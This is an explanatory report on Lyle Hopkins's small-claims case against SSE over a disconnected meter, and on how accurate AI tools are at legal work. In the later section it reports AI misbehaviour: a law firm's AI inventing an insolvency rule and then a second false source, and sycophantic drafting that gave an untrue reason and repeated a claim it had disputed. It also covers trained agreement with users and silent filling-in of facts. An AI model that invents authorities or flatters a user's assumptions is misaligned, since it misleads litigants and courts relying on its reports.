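### Who had to prove what

In a civil case, whoever asserts a fact normally has to prove that it is more likely true than not. If SSE had sued for the debt, it would have had to show that Hopkins owed the money. Because Hopkins sued instead, in practice he needed evidence that the meter was disconnected, that he had told SSE, and that the demands had continued anyway.

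SSE put Hopkins to proof on some points, meaning that he had to prove them and SSE didn't have to show they were wrong. The press reports don't say which points these were. Suppose one was that he had emailed SSE in 2024 to report the dead meter. The judge might believe him if he said from memory that he had sent the email, but a barrister can easily cast doubt on a two-year-old memory. If he produced the email and SSE's reply, SSE would have very little left to dispute.

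Putting a claimant to proof works well against people who have thrown their letters away but badly against someone with a complete file, because a defendant who does this usually has no account of its own to rely on when the claimant produces the document. The barrister could question what Hopkins's documents meant, but could not supply facts for which SSE had no evidence.

### The judge's findings

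The judge wrote that SSE had put Hopkins through a "long and painful process" in the dispute about £1,091, and described it as "a rollercoaster ride and not a good one". The judge also found that Hopkins "could not have done more to tell the defendant of the circumstances", which probably mattered more in law.

SSE therefore could not argue that he had taken too long to report the disconnected meter. The finding helps his claim for compensation too, because claimants are expected to take reasonable steps to limit their losses. The judge had also found that SSE knew it was billing a household, which makes it hard to blame the bills on an honest mistake in old records.

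The published extracts do not mention deemed contracts. The judge may have decided that Hopkins could not have had a contract for a meter that supplied no electricity, or only that SSE had billed one home twice. Hopkins owes nothing either way, but the reason matters to others with disconnected meters because the first would apply to many more people.

### The declaration that he did not owe £1,091

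The declaration settles the matter between Hopkins and SSE, so SSE cannot later sue him for the £1,091, and a company that bought the debt would have nothing to collect. Before the hearing, SSE could have waited to sue, since a creditor generally has six years from an unpaid bill to start a claim. A householder who refuses to pay but takes no further action still faces a possible claim and letters demanding payment.

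A declaration does not order anyone to act, so this one did not require SSE to close the account, recall the file from its debt collectors or correct anything it had told a credit reference agency. It also covered only a particular sum. SSE could in theory present any new charges for the old meter as a separate debt, although it would have to explain why the judge's reasons did not apply to them too. An order to close the account would have given Hopkins more protection against new charges, but it is not clear whether he asked for one.

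### The £750 for distress and inconvenience

A customer whose supplier breaks a contract can claim for financial loss, but English courts do not usually award money for distress alone, such as worry or lost sleep. The Court of Appeal set out the main exceptions in Watts v Morrow in 1991, a case about a careless house survey. A judge can compensate distress if the purpose of the contract was to provide pleasure or peace of mind, as with a holiday. A judge can also compensate physical inconvenience caused by the breach, and any distress that results directly from that inconvenience.

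An electricity contract is not much like a contract for a holiday. A more awkward problem for Hopkins was that he denied owing anything for the old meter, so he could hardly sue SSE for breaking a contract to supply electricity through it. He would have had to rely on the contract for the working meter, for example by arguing that SSE had run his account carelessly.

Two kinds of statutory claim allow broader compensation. The *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* allows damages for anxiety and financial loss caused by harassment. Data protection law allows compensation for distress when an organisation mishandles personal information, which can include recording a debt that someone does not owe.

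The press reports do not give the legal basis for the £750. It could have been contract or data protection. Harassment is the least likely, because Hopkins told Rose that he would include it if he were claiming again. SSE had 21 days to appeal if it thought the award had no legal basis, and it told Times Higher Education that it would pay.

The award was 15 times the Energy Ombudsman's average of around £50. Rose reports that the judge would have allowed more if Hopkins had claimed it. Judges usually keep to the amount claimed because the defendant has prepared for a claim of that size. A company might not send a barrister to contest a £750 claim but might well send one for £5,000.

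A claimant who realises they claimed too little can ask to amend the claim and pay any extra fee. If the £750 and the £250 were Hopkins's only money claims, they came to exactly £1,000 before interest. Claiming another £500 would have added only £48 to the court fees, leaving interest aside.

### The warning about further debt collection

In the judgment seen by Times Higher Education, the court finds that debt collection by SSE or its agents, "should it continue, amounts to harassment". This covers outside debt collectors as well as SSE's own staff. Rose reports that the judge put this warning in a recital.

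SSE could not be punished just for ignoring the recital, because a recital is not a command. An injunction would have been much stronger. Under the Protection from Harassment Act, breaking a harassment injunction without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The person it protects can also apply for an arrest warrant. It is not clear whether Hopkins asked for an injunction, and a judge would be unlikely to grant one that nobody had requested.

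The recital is still useful as evidence. The Act applies to people who know, or ought to know, that their conduct amounts to harassment. Someone ought to know if a reasonable person with the same information would think it was harassment. SSE has had a judge's warning since 20 July, so it would struggle to claim ignorance. The Act also provides a defence for conduct that was reasonable in the circumstances, but collecting a debt that a court has declared not to exist would be hard to justify as reasonable. Hopkins would have to bring a new claim, though, and another judge would decide it.

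Hopkins told Rose that he received a new demand for the money three days after judgment. The Times Higher Education report, published about three days after the demand, does not mention it. Rose does not say whether the demand came from SSE or a debt collector. A billing system may have produced it before anyone at SSE had acted on the judgment.

The new demand would not be enough by itself for a harassment claim, because the Act requires conduct on at least two occasions when there is one victim. Hopkins might also be able to rely on earlier letters. A second demand after the judgment would make his position much stronger, since SSE could no longer plausibly claim that the letter was already in the system.

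### Why the credit score claim failed

The judge dismissed the £250 claim because it did not appear to be one that the law recognises and, in any event, Hopkins had not proved a loss. But the courts do sometimes compensate people for damage to their credit, and the best-known example involved a customer in a rather similar position.

In December 1998 a Mr Durkin bought a £1,499 laptop on credit from PC World in Aberdeen. He returned it the next day because it had no internal modem. The lender, HFC, kept asking for payments and then told credit reference agencies, which keep the records lenders consult, that he had defaulted. The entries stayed on his file until about 2005 or 2006.

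*Durkin v DSG Retail Limited and another* reached the UK Supreme Court, where Lord Hodge (2014) gave the judgment. He held that HFC had a duty to investigate before reporting a default because it knew Durkin disputed the agreement. HFC had made no enquiries. Durkin received £8,000 for the injury to his credit, more than 15 years after he bought the laptop.

Durkin had sued for negligence, which gave the court a legal wrong to consider. A claim for "the impact on my credit score" describes a type of harm without identifying what the defendant did wrong. Hopkins could have pleaded a version of Durkin's case in four steps:

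1. SSE told a credit reference agency that he had failed to pay.
2. SSE knew that he disputed the debt.
3. SSE did not take reasonable care to check whether he owed it.
4. The entry damaged his credit.

He had very good evidence for the second step, and probably for the third. The first may have been the problem, as neither press report mentions any entry on his credit file. A copy of the file showing a missed payment reported by SSE would have proved the first step, but a fall in his credit score would not, since a score can change for many reasons.

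Durkin's case also shows how strict courts can be about proof of loss. The trial judge had awarded him another £6,880 for extra interest and £101,794 for missing a rise in the value of a Spanish property. The Scottish appeal court removed both awards because it found no adequate evidence of how much Durkin would have used interest-free credit cards, or that losing access to them had stopped him from buying the property. The Supreme Court could not restore either award. The £8,000 award stood partly because HFC did not dispute that it would owe that amount if it had breached its duty.

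The evidence for £250 could have been fairly simple, such as a letter refusing him a phone contract because of SSE's entry, or two loan quotes showing what the entry had cost him. Durkin was a Scottish appeal, so it does not strictly bind courts in England, but an English judge would give it a lot of weight.

Data protection law allowed a claim that did not depend on a lost loan. Panopticon's *Damages under section 13 DPA* explains that, under the old rules, people could get compensation for distress only if they had also suffered financial harm. In *Halliday v Creation Consumer Finance Ltd (CCF)* (Arden, 2013), the Court of Appeal heard an appeal by a consumer who, like Hopkins, represented himself. He had bought a television on credit, and the lender later caused an incorrect entry on his credit record. The court treated a token £1 as enough financial harm and awarded him £750 for distress,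 the same sum that Hopkins received for distress and inconvenience.

Two years later, in Vidal-Hall v Google, the Court of Appeal removed the requirement for financial harm, which had been in section 13(2) of the Data Protection Act (Panopticon, *Google and the DPA*). The current legislation expressly includes distress. Hopkins could therefore have argued that SSE held or shared inaccurate information about him and that this had distressed him. He would still have had to prove both points, and he might not have received any more money, because a court will not compensate the same distress twice.

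### What SSE has to pay

Times Higher Education puts the total at £1,087.88, made up of the £750, interest and Hopkins's costs as a claimant. It does not break down the remaining £337.88. At the usual 8%, interest on £750 is £60 a year, but the judge could have chosen a different rate, and the date interest began is not public. The costs can include only what the small claims rules allow.

The total is close to the £1,091 that SSE had demanded, but the two sums are unrelated. SSE has to pay the total and has lost the £1,091, which makes £2,178.88 before the cost of its barrister. Hopkins estimated that he spent at least 100 hours on the case. Even at 100 hours, the whole payment comes to less than £11 an hour, below the adult minimum wage, and some of it only repays money he had spent on the case.

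### The offer he refused

Hopkins told Rose that SSE had offered him more than the court eventually awarded. The offer came with confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, which typically require a person to keep a settlement private and not criticise the other side. He refused it because he wanted the facts to be public. It is not known how much SSE offered or whether it also offered to cancel the £1,091.

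By refusing, he gave up some money and risked getting nothing. He was much less likely to have to pay SSE's legal costs, because rule 27.14 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* does not treat a refusal as unreasonable in itself. On 31 July, 11 days after Hopkins's hearing, the Court of Appeal explained how narrow the exception for unreasonable behaviour is.

In that case, Steven Orton sued Barclays for about £2,750 over payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments if a borrower cannot make them. He made four offers to settle, the last for £1,690. The bank offered nothing and invited him to drop the claim. He dropped it 12 days before the trial because hiring a barrister would have used up most of what he could win. A district judge decided he had behaved unreasonably by waiting so long and ordered him to pay Barclays £2,132.88.

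The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. In *Steven Orton v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Lady Justice Cockerill (2026) held that a judge must start from the position that neither side pays the other's legal costs. A party that wants its costs must prove that the other side's conduct had no reasonable explanation. Otherwise, she warned, "well-resourced parties" could get around the rule by sending letters with deadlines. She also discussed *Dammermann v Lanyon Bowdler*, a 2017 case closer to Hopkins's, in which the Court of Appeal decided that rejecting a fairly generous offer did not justify a costs order.

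Hopkins's explanation for refusing the offer was reasonable, because SSE wanted his silence, which it could not have obtained by winning at the hearing. Comparing the offer and the award in pounds therefore leaves out part of what he would have given up by accepting. The judge awarded him his costs, so the refusal does not seem to have counted against him, although the judge may not have known about it.

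### Whether he could have won £5,000

Hopkins told Rose that if Claude Fable had been available earlier, he would probably have claimed around £5,000. He would have added harassment and left out the credit claim, and he said this version would have fitted better with the cases Fable found. Rose does not name those cases, but Ferguson v British Gas, a 2009 Court of Appeal decision, is the obvious case to test his view against.

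Lisa Ferguson moved from British Gas to another supplier in May 2006. For about six months from August, British Gas sent her bills and threatened to cut off her gas, take her to court and report her to credit reference agencies. Staff sometimes apologised and promised that the letters would stop, but they kept coming. She sued for £10,000, half for distress and half for lost time and expenses, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's *Claims for harassment and damages*.

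British Gas asked the court to throw out the claim before trial. Nearly Legal's *The Gas Man Cometh* (2009) sets out the company's arguments. British Gas argued that Ferguson knew the threats were unjustified and so could not have felt harassed. Lord Justice Jacob called this "absurd", because victims of harassment almost always know it is unjustified. British Gas also argued that letters sent automatically by a computer could not be harassment. Jacob rejected that too, writing that the system must at times have seemed like "a monster machine out of control".

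British Gas also argued that Ferguson had to identify a particular person at the company who knew about the harassment. The judges sided with her on this point, but only provisionally. According to 5RB's *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd*, a company would probably be taken to know what its employees knew, even if senior managers had never heard of the case. This matters to customers, who rarely know who inside a company has read their emails.

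The Court of Appeal found it strongly arguable that the letters were serious enough to be harassment, and let the claim continue. It did not decide that British Gas had harassed Ferguson, and it awarded her no damages. Francis Davey, a barrister, wrote in a comment on Nearly Legal's article that the case never reached trial. Hopkins could have used the case to argue that his claim deserved a hearing, but not to show how much the judge should award.

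The facts look similar to Ferguson's. SSE also demanded money that the customer did not owe, and Hopkins had also explained this repeatedly. His dispute lasted longer than Ferguson's six months, and it involved debt collectors even after the ombudsman had found in his favour. The judge was willing to use the word harassment, at least about future letters.

However, the conduct has to be more than irritating. CPAG describes the threshold as "oppressive and unacceptable", and the same conduct can be a criminal offence. The press reports don't include how many letters Hopkins received or what threats they contained. SSE could also have argued that it was reasonable to pursue a disputed bill until the ombudsman rejected it, which would have left the judge a shorter period to consider. The recital is about what would happen if collection continued, so it does not establish that the earlier letters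 had met that threshold.

Roberts v Bank of Scotland gives a better idea of the sums involved. In 2013, the Court of Appeal upheld a £7,500 award to a customer whose bank had called her 547 times about her accounts. An award of £5,000 looks ambitious for Hopkins unless SSE's collectors were nearly as persistent. The judge's remark about allowing more suggests that Hopkins could have won more than £750, perhaps even without adding a harassment claim.

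A claim of that size would also have cost £551 in court fees instead of £155. Adding harassment could have moved the case off the small claims track, which excludes harassment claims relating to residential premises. That exclusion seems to be aimed at landlords, but SSE could have argued that it also covered demands about someone's home. A judge could also have decided that the case was too complicated for the track.

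If SSE had succeeded, Hopkins would have lost most of his protection against its legal costs. Refusing its offer would also have been riskier, because the rules on formal offers could have applied. With a small claim, he could refuse the money and keep his right to talk about the case without that risk. Claiming £1,500 or £2,000 for distress would probably have been better than claiming £5,000 for harassment.

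He cannot simply bring the larger claim, because courts usually stop people from suing again over matters they could reasonably have raised the first time. Demands sent after the judgment are different because he could not have raised them in the first case.

### Why other courts do not have to follow the judgment

A county court judgment binds the parties but no other court. If another householder sues SSE over a disconnected meter, even in Oxford, the judge can reach the opposite conclusion. Decisions of the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court bind the county court in England and Wales, so Orton is more useful than Hopkins's case to the next claimant who refuses an offer.

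The Orton case also shows that county court judges have little authority over each other. After rejecting Orton's first appeal, the circuit judge in Middlesbrough set out a four-stage test for when someone on the small claims track has behaved unreasonably. The Court of Appeal held that he was wrong to do so and that the test was unnecessary.

A claimant may not be able to cite Hopkins's judgment. A 2001 practice direction generally prevents parties from citing county court decisions, but it makes an exception in the county court itself where no higher court has decided the point. A dispute about a disconnected meter might fall within that exception. The claimant would first need a copy of the judgment, and few small claims judgments are published.

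## How accurate AI models are at legal work

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word or part of a word is likely to come next and adding one to the text. Training gives it patterns from a vast number of documents, but it cannot look up the documents themselves. Unless the model also has a search tool, nothing in this process checks whether a statement is true.

Legal references are easy to imitate because their form is regular. A reference to an English case has two names with a "v" between them, a year, an abbreviation for the court and a number. For a famous case, the text a model is most likely to produce is usually correct, because many training documents repeat it. For an obscure case, or a point that no case supports, the model can still produce a reference in the right format. Readers can't tell an invented reference from a real one by the writing alone.

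### The insolvency rule that did not exist

The Pinsent Masons case began in March 2026, when the firm asked the High Court to move an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else. The draft order also released him from liability for those cases. The judge doubted that the court could grant this release for company liquidations and asked what power it had to do so. Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, describes how the firm answered, using 59 pages of chats between a junior solicitor and the firm's AI.

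The AI first suggested rule 12.39 of the insolvency rules, which covers inspecting court files. The solicitor then asked about rule 12.37, and the AI answered that rule 12.37(5) expressly allowed release. When the solicitor asked for the exact words, it produced a provision with parts (a) and (b). The real rule 12.37(5) only limits who can apply when one of the outgoing practitioners is an administrator.

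The AI's answer included a warning to check the wording on legislation.gov.uk, and the AI gave similar warnings on 30 March, the day the letter went to court. The solicitor apparently never checked. A partner and a senior associate approved the letter without looking up the rule. The judge looked it up and found that the quoted words were not in the insolvency rules.

When the court asked for an explanation, the solicitor went back to the AI, which gave another wrong source for the words, rule 12.37(8). The solicitor then pasted in the whole of rule 12.37. Because the AI now had the text to work from, it correctly answered that the words did not appear there.

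Mullen had no statement from the junior solicitor and made no final findings about the lawyers. But the chats show that professional training and two layers of supervision did not stop the mistake.

### What searching fixes and what it misses

Retrieval-augmented generation automates what the solicitor eventually did by hand. The system searches a collection of legal documents, adds the most relevant passages to the user's question, and has the model write an answer based on them. The model doesn't have to reproduce a rule from its training, and the user can open the source.

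Retrieval greatly reduced hallucinations in early tests. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, found that general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. For research tools with retrieval, the figure was 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These figures are for older models and are now mainly of historical interest.

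*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight retrieval systems, made by pairing two search methods with four models, on 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. The best system overall, GPT-5 with a keyword search, made at least one unsupported statement in 8% of its civil code answers and 20% of its data protection answers. The worst system did so in 48% of its data protection answers.

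Only 1.5% of the best system's statements about data protection were unsupported. But each answer contained about 18 statements, so one answer in five included at least one that was unsupported. An unsupported statement may still be true, but a litigant who repeats it in court has nothing to back it up.

A real source can also be the wrong one to rely on. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the test should be whether an authority supports the particular claim, taking into account the jurisdiction, the date and the standing of the source. In a dispute like Hopkins's, several errors could survive a search:

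- **A real case misdescribed.** The search finds the right judgment, but the model presents one side's argument as the court's decision.
- **The wrong country's law.** A question about debt collectors that doesn't mention England may bring up the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which is American.
- **Overruled authority.** An old judgment may still say that compensation for distress under data protection law requires financial harm, a requirement the Court of Appeal removed in 2015.
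- **A missed claim.** Someone who asks only about their credit score may get an accurate answer about credit scores and never learn that they could have claimed for harassment.

The missed claim is the hardest to catch because there is nothing on the page to check, as Hopkins found with harassment.

### Why a model agrees with its user

Developers train models partly on people's judgments about which answers are better, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Scaling Justice* (Markovich, 2026) suggests that such sycophancy may also serve a commercial purpose, as a way to stop users leaving.

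People in a legal dispute often want reassurance. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, describes people who told chatbots they felt "lost and powerless", and one who wanted validation for a possible medical negligence claim.

Suppose a customer asks an AI model, "SSE's demands have ruined my credit score, so how much can I claim?" The customer is assuming that SSE reported the debt, that the report did damage and that the law compensates for it. A good answer would first ask what is on the customer's credit file, while a sycophantic one would just suggest a sum. If the customer then asks for supporting cases and a draft claim, the draft soon has a section on the credit damage and a list of authorities, although nobody has checked the assumptions.

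The chats in Mullen's judgment show the same drift. While drafting the reply to the court, the solicitor asked the AI to add a reason for having cited rule 12.37(5). The AI's answer began "Good point" and gave a reason that the judge found untrue on the evidence available. Later the solicitor insisted that the firm had not presented the invented words as a quotation. The AI disagreed and explained why, but in its next draft for the court it still wrote that the firm had not intended a direct quotation.

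### How the models scored

Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared ChatGPT and three specialist legal products with human lawyers in July 2025. Large law firms supplied 200 questions about US law, along with model answers. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions within two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

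The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT, which had web search switched on, got 80% for accuracy, the same as the specialist products' average, but scored six points lower than they did for citing good sources.

This is a strong result for a general chatbot, but the test suited AI in some ways. The questions were clear and specified which jurisdiction to search. The lawyers wrote shorter answers and may have lost marks for leaving things out. Companies could also withdraw their products before publication, which tends to remove bad results. The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question, particularly where the answer depended on context or judgment.

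In September 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights, and had its experts mark the answers. Perplexity came top with 71%, ChatGPT was fifth with 64%, and Meta AI was last with 55%. The marks also covered clarity, usefulness and suitable warnings, so ChatGPT's score does not mean that 36% of its answers were wrong. No human adviser took the test for comparison.

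The legal mistakes could lose people money. Gemini advised a customer to withhold payment from a builder who had done a bad job. Which? warned that this could put the customer in breach of contract. ChatGPT did not explain that only some broadband companies have signed a voluntary code on speeds. The researchers also asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, deliberately overstating the £20,000 limit. Neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the figure.

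Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) ran the test most relevant to someone writing a skeleton argument, reported in *Who Checks the Citations?*. They gave 92 requests for US legal documents to eight ChatGPT models, each the free default in its time, and checked more than 8,000 case citations against legal databases. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference.

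About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document than GPT-3.5 had, and less famous ones, which makes their citations harder to check.

Those percentages are per citation, and a document usually has several citations. If errors fell at random, a skeleton argument citing ten cases would have a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate, and a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. But errors probably cluster in difficult subjects, so some documents would have none and others several. The test also did not count misdescriptions of real cases.

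None of these tests included GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable, the models Hopkins used later. The tests are a better guide to the older ChatGPT he began with, which he remembered as poor at checking law. GPT-5.5 and Fable are far more capable in general and would probably score higher. But GPT-5.1 cited cases less accurately than GPT-4o, so a newer model may not always be better at this.

Specialist tools may also have a bigger advantage in Britain than the American results suggest. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) is an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, which funds social research. It reports that models built for law are more reliable than general ones on UK legal tasks. One possible reason is that general models are trained on much more American law than English law.

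### When the person asking is not a lawyer

Law firms wrote the questions in the Vals test. A lawyer who writes a legal question has already worked out which facts matter, removed the rest and identified the area of law. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that such tests therefore measure the best a model can do. People without lawyers bury important facts in long stories, leave others out, and start from mistaken ideas about the law.

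Lou and Shin altered a sample of multiple-choice questions from a legal benchmark to make them more like the questions people like Hopkins ask. Three models did worse on the altered versions. Lou and Shin also cite research in which models given incomplete requests filled in the missing facts 41.1% of the time, without saying so, instead of asking. In a case like Hopkins's, a model might assume that the customer had told the supplier about the dead meter, and if he had not, much of its advice would be wrong.

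Das and colleagues similarly found that the systems generally hallucinated less on questions written from a legal expert's point of view than on those written from a citizen's. The systems did especially badly on questions containing a false assumption, although the main set had only 13 of these.

Bouzekrai, a law student who volunteers at a University of Sussex housing clinic, describes a real client in *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (Bouzekrai, 2026). The client arrived with nine legal grounds against her landlord, clearly influenced by AI. Her problems were real and her case was logically organised, but some of the AI's advice was incomplete and some was wrong in ways that mattered. The clinic was able to go through it with her.

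One client's case cannot show how often this happens, and better evidence is scarce. Sargeant found no study in a UK justice setting of how AI-assisted advice or decisions affected the people concerned. In the studies she reviewed, researchers mostly asked staff whether the tools saved time. A fair study would also need to compare AI with what people would otherwise have used. Markovich, who runs a trade association for justice technology, points out that friends and online forums are often wrong too, and that many people get no help at all.

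### Using a second AI to check the first

A litigant short of time might ask another model to look for false citations. Liu and colleagues tested this by planting errors in extracts from US court documents and adding some real mistakes made by AI models. The table shows how many of the errors each checker found and how many of its warnings were correct.

| Checker | Errors found | Warnings that were correct |
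|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with search | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 with search found most of the errors, but about three in five of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. Some false alarms occurred because a genuine case was missing from the free database. Gemini flagged about two-thirds of those missing cases as false.

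A second model is therefore useful for deciding what to check first, but a litigant who relied on it alone could leave in a false case or delete a real one that would have helped.

### Why the number of court cases is not an error rate

The best-known record of AI errors in court is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By October the total had reached 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

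Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data, analysed the American entries on 12 October. Of 1,492 cases, 885 (59%) involved litigants in person and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Vaquill did not publish a worldwide split.

These figures can't show how often AI gets the law wrong, because nobody knows how many people used it. A thousand bad filings would be a serious problem if 10,000 people had used AI, but a minor one if ten million had. The 59% figure also doesn't show that litigants in person are more careless than lawyers, because we don't know how many of each used AI.

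The count also misses many false citations. It includes one only if someone notices it, the court addresses it and the decision becomes public. Many disputes settle before a decision, and few small claims judgments are published, so the count would probably miss an invented case cited in a hearing like Hopkins's. But the total can rise simply because judges have started looking harder for false citations.

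The database also does not give a fair comparison of AI models. Among American cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found about 57 that named ChatGPT or another GPT model and 14 that named Claude. That could just mean that more lawyers use ChatGPT, and in most cases the court did not identify the tool.

### Checking Ferguson v British Gas

A model might draft this sentence for a customer's skeleton argument: "In Ferguson v British Gas, the Court of Appeal held that computer-generated bills amount to harassment." The sentence sounds right and the case is real, but the customer must still check four things.

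To check that the case exists, the customer searches for both names in its full title, Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd, on the National Archives website or BAILII, another free collection of judgments. A blog post or AI summary that mentions the case is not enough, because it may repeat someone else's mistake.

The correct citation has the year 2009, the letters EWCA Civ (for the civil division of the Court of Appeal in England and Wales) and the number 46. If the model has written 64, the citation belongs to a different judgment. The customer should use the model's citation to look up the judgment and check that the names match.

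**Does the passage say what the draft claims?** The sentence fails this check. The Court of Appeal was deciding only whether Ferguson's claim could go to trial, and it rejected the argument that automated letters could never be harassment, so the draft should say that such letters "can amount to" harassment. The customer also needs to read a few paragraphs on either side, because judgments set out the losing side's arguments at length and a model can easily present one as the court's view. If the draft quotes the judgment, the customer can check the quotation in seconds by searching the page for the exact words.

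**Is it still good law?** A judgment stays online after a higher court has overruled it, often without a warning on the page. Subscription services such as Westlaw and Lexis track what later courts have said about a case, and a student like Hopkins may have access through a university library. Anyone else can search the free sites for later judgments that mention Ferguson, starting with the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal. In Roberts v Bank of Scotland, the 2013 case about 547 phone calls, the Court of Appeal again accepted that a company's pursuit of a customer could be harassment, which suggests that Ferguson is still good law. The customer should also check on legislation.gov.uk that Parliament has not changed the relevant part of the Protection from Harassment Act.

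Checking a case like Ferguson this way might take 20 minutes. At that rate, checking a skeleton argument would take an hour if it cited three authorities and five hours if it cited 15.

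## How much of the result was due to AI

"AI was the difference between coping and not," Hopkins told Rose. He was talking about getting through the work and did not say that AI had won him the case. AI could also have affected his decision to sue or the judge's decision, and the evidence differs at each stage.

### Whether he would have sued anyway

Before Hopkins went to court, he had refused to pay, tried to change supplier and complained to the ombudsman. Someone that persistent might well have sued without a chatbot. Starting a small claim takes little more than a form and a fee, and at that point he probably had only the old version of ChatGPT that he later criticised.

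The argument for giving AI some credit is that fairly small amounts of hassle put people off. Private tenants in England can pay £47 to ask a tribunal to review a rent increase, but only about 0.1% of them do, according to *Why the Government's flagship rent policy won't survive contact with AI* (Loosemore, 2026). Loosemore, who helped set up the UK's Government Digital Service, blames the effort of finding tenancy agreements and repair requests in old emails, and expects AI to remove much of it.

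Tamires Camal Taquidir, the freelancer who won £7,000 with help from the AI law firm Garfield AI, also said she had been put off because recovering the money seemed likely to be too stressful, expensive and time-consuming. She said Garfield made it possible. The firm's founder, Philip Young, said in Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, "Without Garfield, this case would not have existed." Young has a commercial interest in saying this, but his client's account was similar.

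Hopkins says nothing like this in either press report. Given how far he had already taken the dispute, he would probably have sued anyway.

### Whether he would have coped

The student's bundle ran to over 100 pages, SSE sent evidence late, and he could not afford a lawyer. Without AI, he would have had to prepare the case himself, perhaps with some free advice. Sorting and numbering 100 pages by hand might take a weekend. Learning enough law to write a skeleton argument would take much longer, and he also had a doctorate to finish.

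However, some of this work was optional, since nobody has to write a skeleton argument or a cross-examination plan for a small claim. He could have gone to the hearing with a numbered set of emails and a one-page summary, which is roughly what people without lawyers are expected to bring. AI let him attempt more than that and then helped him manage the extra work.

The late evidence supports his statement better because SSE controlled the timing. Without a quick answer to it, he would have faced a barrister in a weaker position and had more reason to take SSE's settlement offer and sign a confidentiality clause. It isn't clear whether the offer came before or after the late evidence.

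Hopkins also had skills that most customers lack. As a teenager he dropped out of college to start a software company, according to *Lyle Hopkins*, his profile on the University of Oxford's computer science department site. He later persuaded his local university to let him try two modules of a master's course in software engineering, did well in both and completed the degree. He went on to lead a team at Cisco, which makes networking equipment. He then took five A-levels, the exams English students usually take at 18, and got the top grade in all of them. For part of that time he was working as chief technical officer of a Californian start-up.

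A second University of Oxford page describes his research project as developing machine learning models that people can interpret. Someone who does this work knows that a model can produce a wrong answer that sounds confident. He is also used to breaking a large job into parts and testing each one. None of this is legal training, but he has taught himself difficult subjects before.

Because of these skills, Hopkins would have coped better than most people without AI, so AI deserves less of the credit. The skills also probably helped him use the tools well, so a customer who copied his method might not benefit as much. An ordinary user might not have noticed that the old ChatGPT was inventing things, or might have spent a day trying to join PDF files.

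His statement is believable for the last few weeks before the hearing, when he had court documents to finish and late evidence to answer. It is less believable for the earlier months, when the deadlines were further apart and the tools were worse.

### Whether he would have won

The best evidence of how much AI mattered is that, according to Rose, the ombudsman had already found in Hopkins's favour. The ombudsman works from documents, so Hopkins had persuaded one independent decision-maker without a skeleton argument or a cross-examination plan. He may have used AI for that complaint too, but the facts were evidently strong enough to win without most of what he later prepared for court.

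The judge's findings also depended heavily on events before the claim. Hopkins "could not have done more" to tell SSE about the meter because he had told it repeatedly and kept the emails. Small claims hearings are informal, so a less polished presentation would not necessarily have hurt him.

AI is more likely to have affected the £750 compensation for distress than the declaration that Hopkins did not owe the £1,091. For the declaration, the judge needed to know that the meter was disconnected and that SSE was billing one home twice. Compensation for distress depends more on how long the dispute lasted and how many times SSE ignored him, and a well-organised file makes both easier to see. The judge criticised SSE after referring to what emerges "when one reads the evidence and the chronology of what happened here".

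AI may also have reduced what he won if the old ChatGPT suggested the figures, since the judge would have allowed more for distress than he claimed. The failed £250 claim over his credit score did little harm by comparison. It didn't increase his court fees, because claims for £750 and £1,000 fall in the same fee band.

AI's share of the result depends on whether Hopkins would have reached the hearing without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he had an 85% chance of winning at a hearing with AI and a 70% chance without it. If he would certainly have reached the hearing either way, AI accounts for 15 of the 85 percentage points, or less than a fifth of the win.

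Suppose there was an even chance that, without AI, he would have settled or given up before the hearing. His chance of winning without AI then drops to 35%, and AI accounts for 50 of the 85 points, more than half. AI's effect at the hearing is the same in both versions, so most of the credit it could deserve is for keeping him in the case, which fits how Hopkins described it.

### What he earned for his time

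Counting the payment and the cancelled debt, Hopkins is £2,178.88 better off than if he had paid the bill. His estimates to Times Higher Education of the time he spent ranged from at least a hundred hours to "hundreds of hours", so the table shows his hourly return for three possible totals.

| Hours spent | Counting the cancelled debt (£2,178.88) | Counting only the payment (£1,087.88) |
|---|---|---|
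| 100 | £21.79 | £10.88 |
| 200 | £10.89 | £5.44 |
| 300 | £7.26 | £3.63 |

The minimum wage for workers aged 21 and over has been £12.71 an hour since April 2026. If the cancelled debt counts in full, Hopkins made more than that provided he spent no more than about 171 hours on the claim. The limit is 85 hours if only the payment counts.

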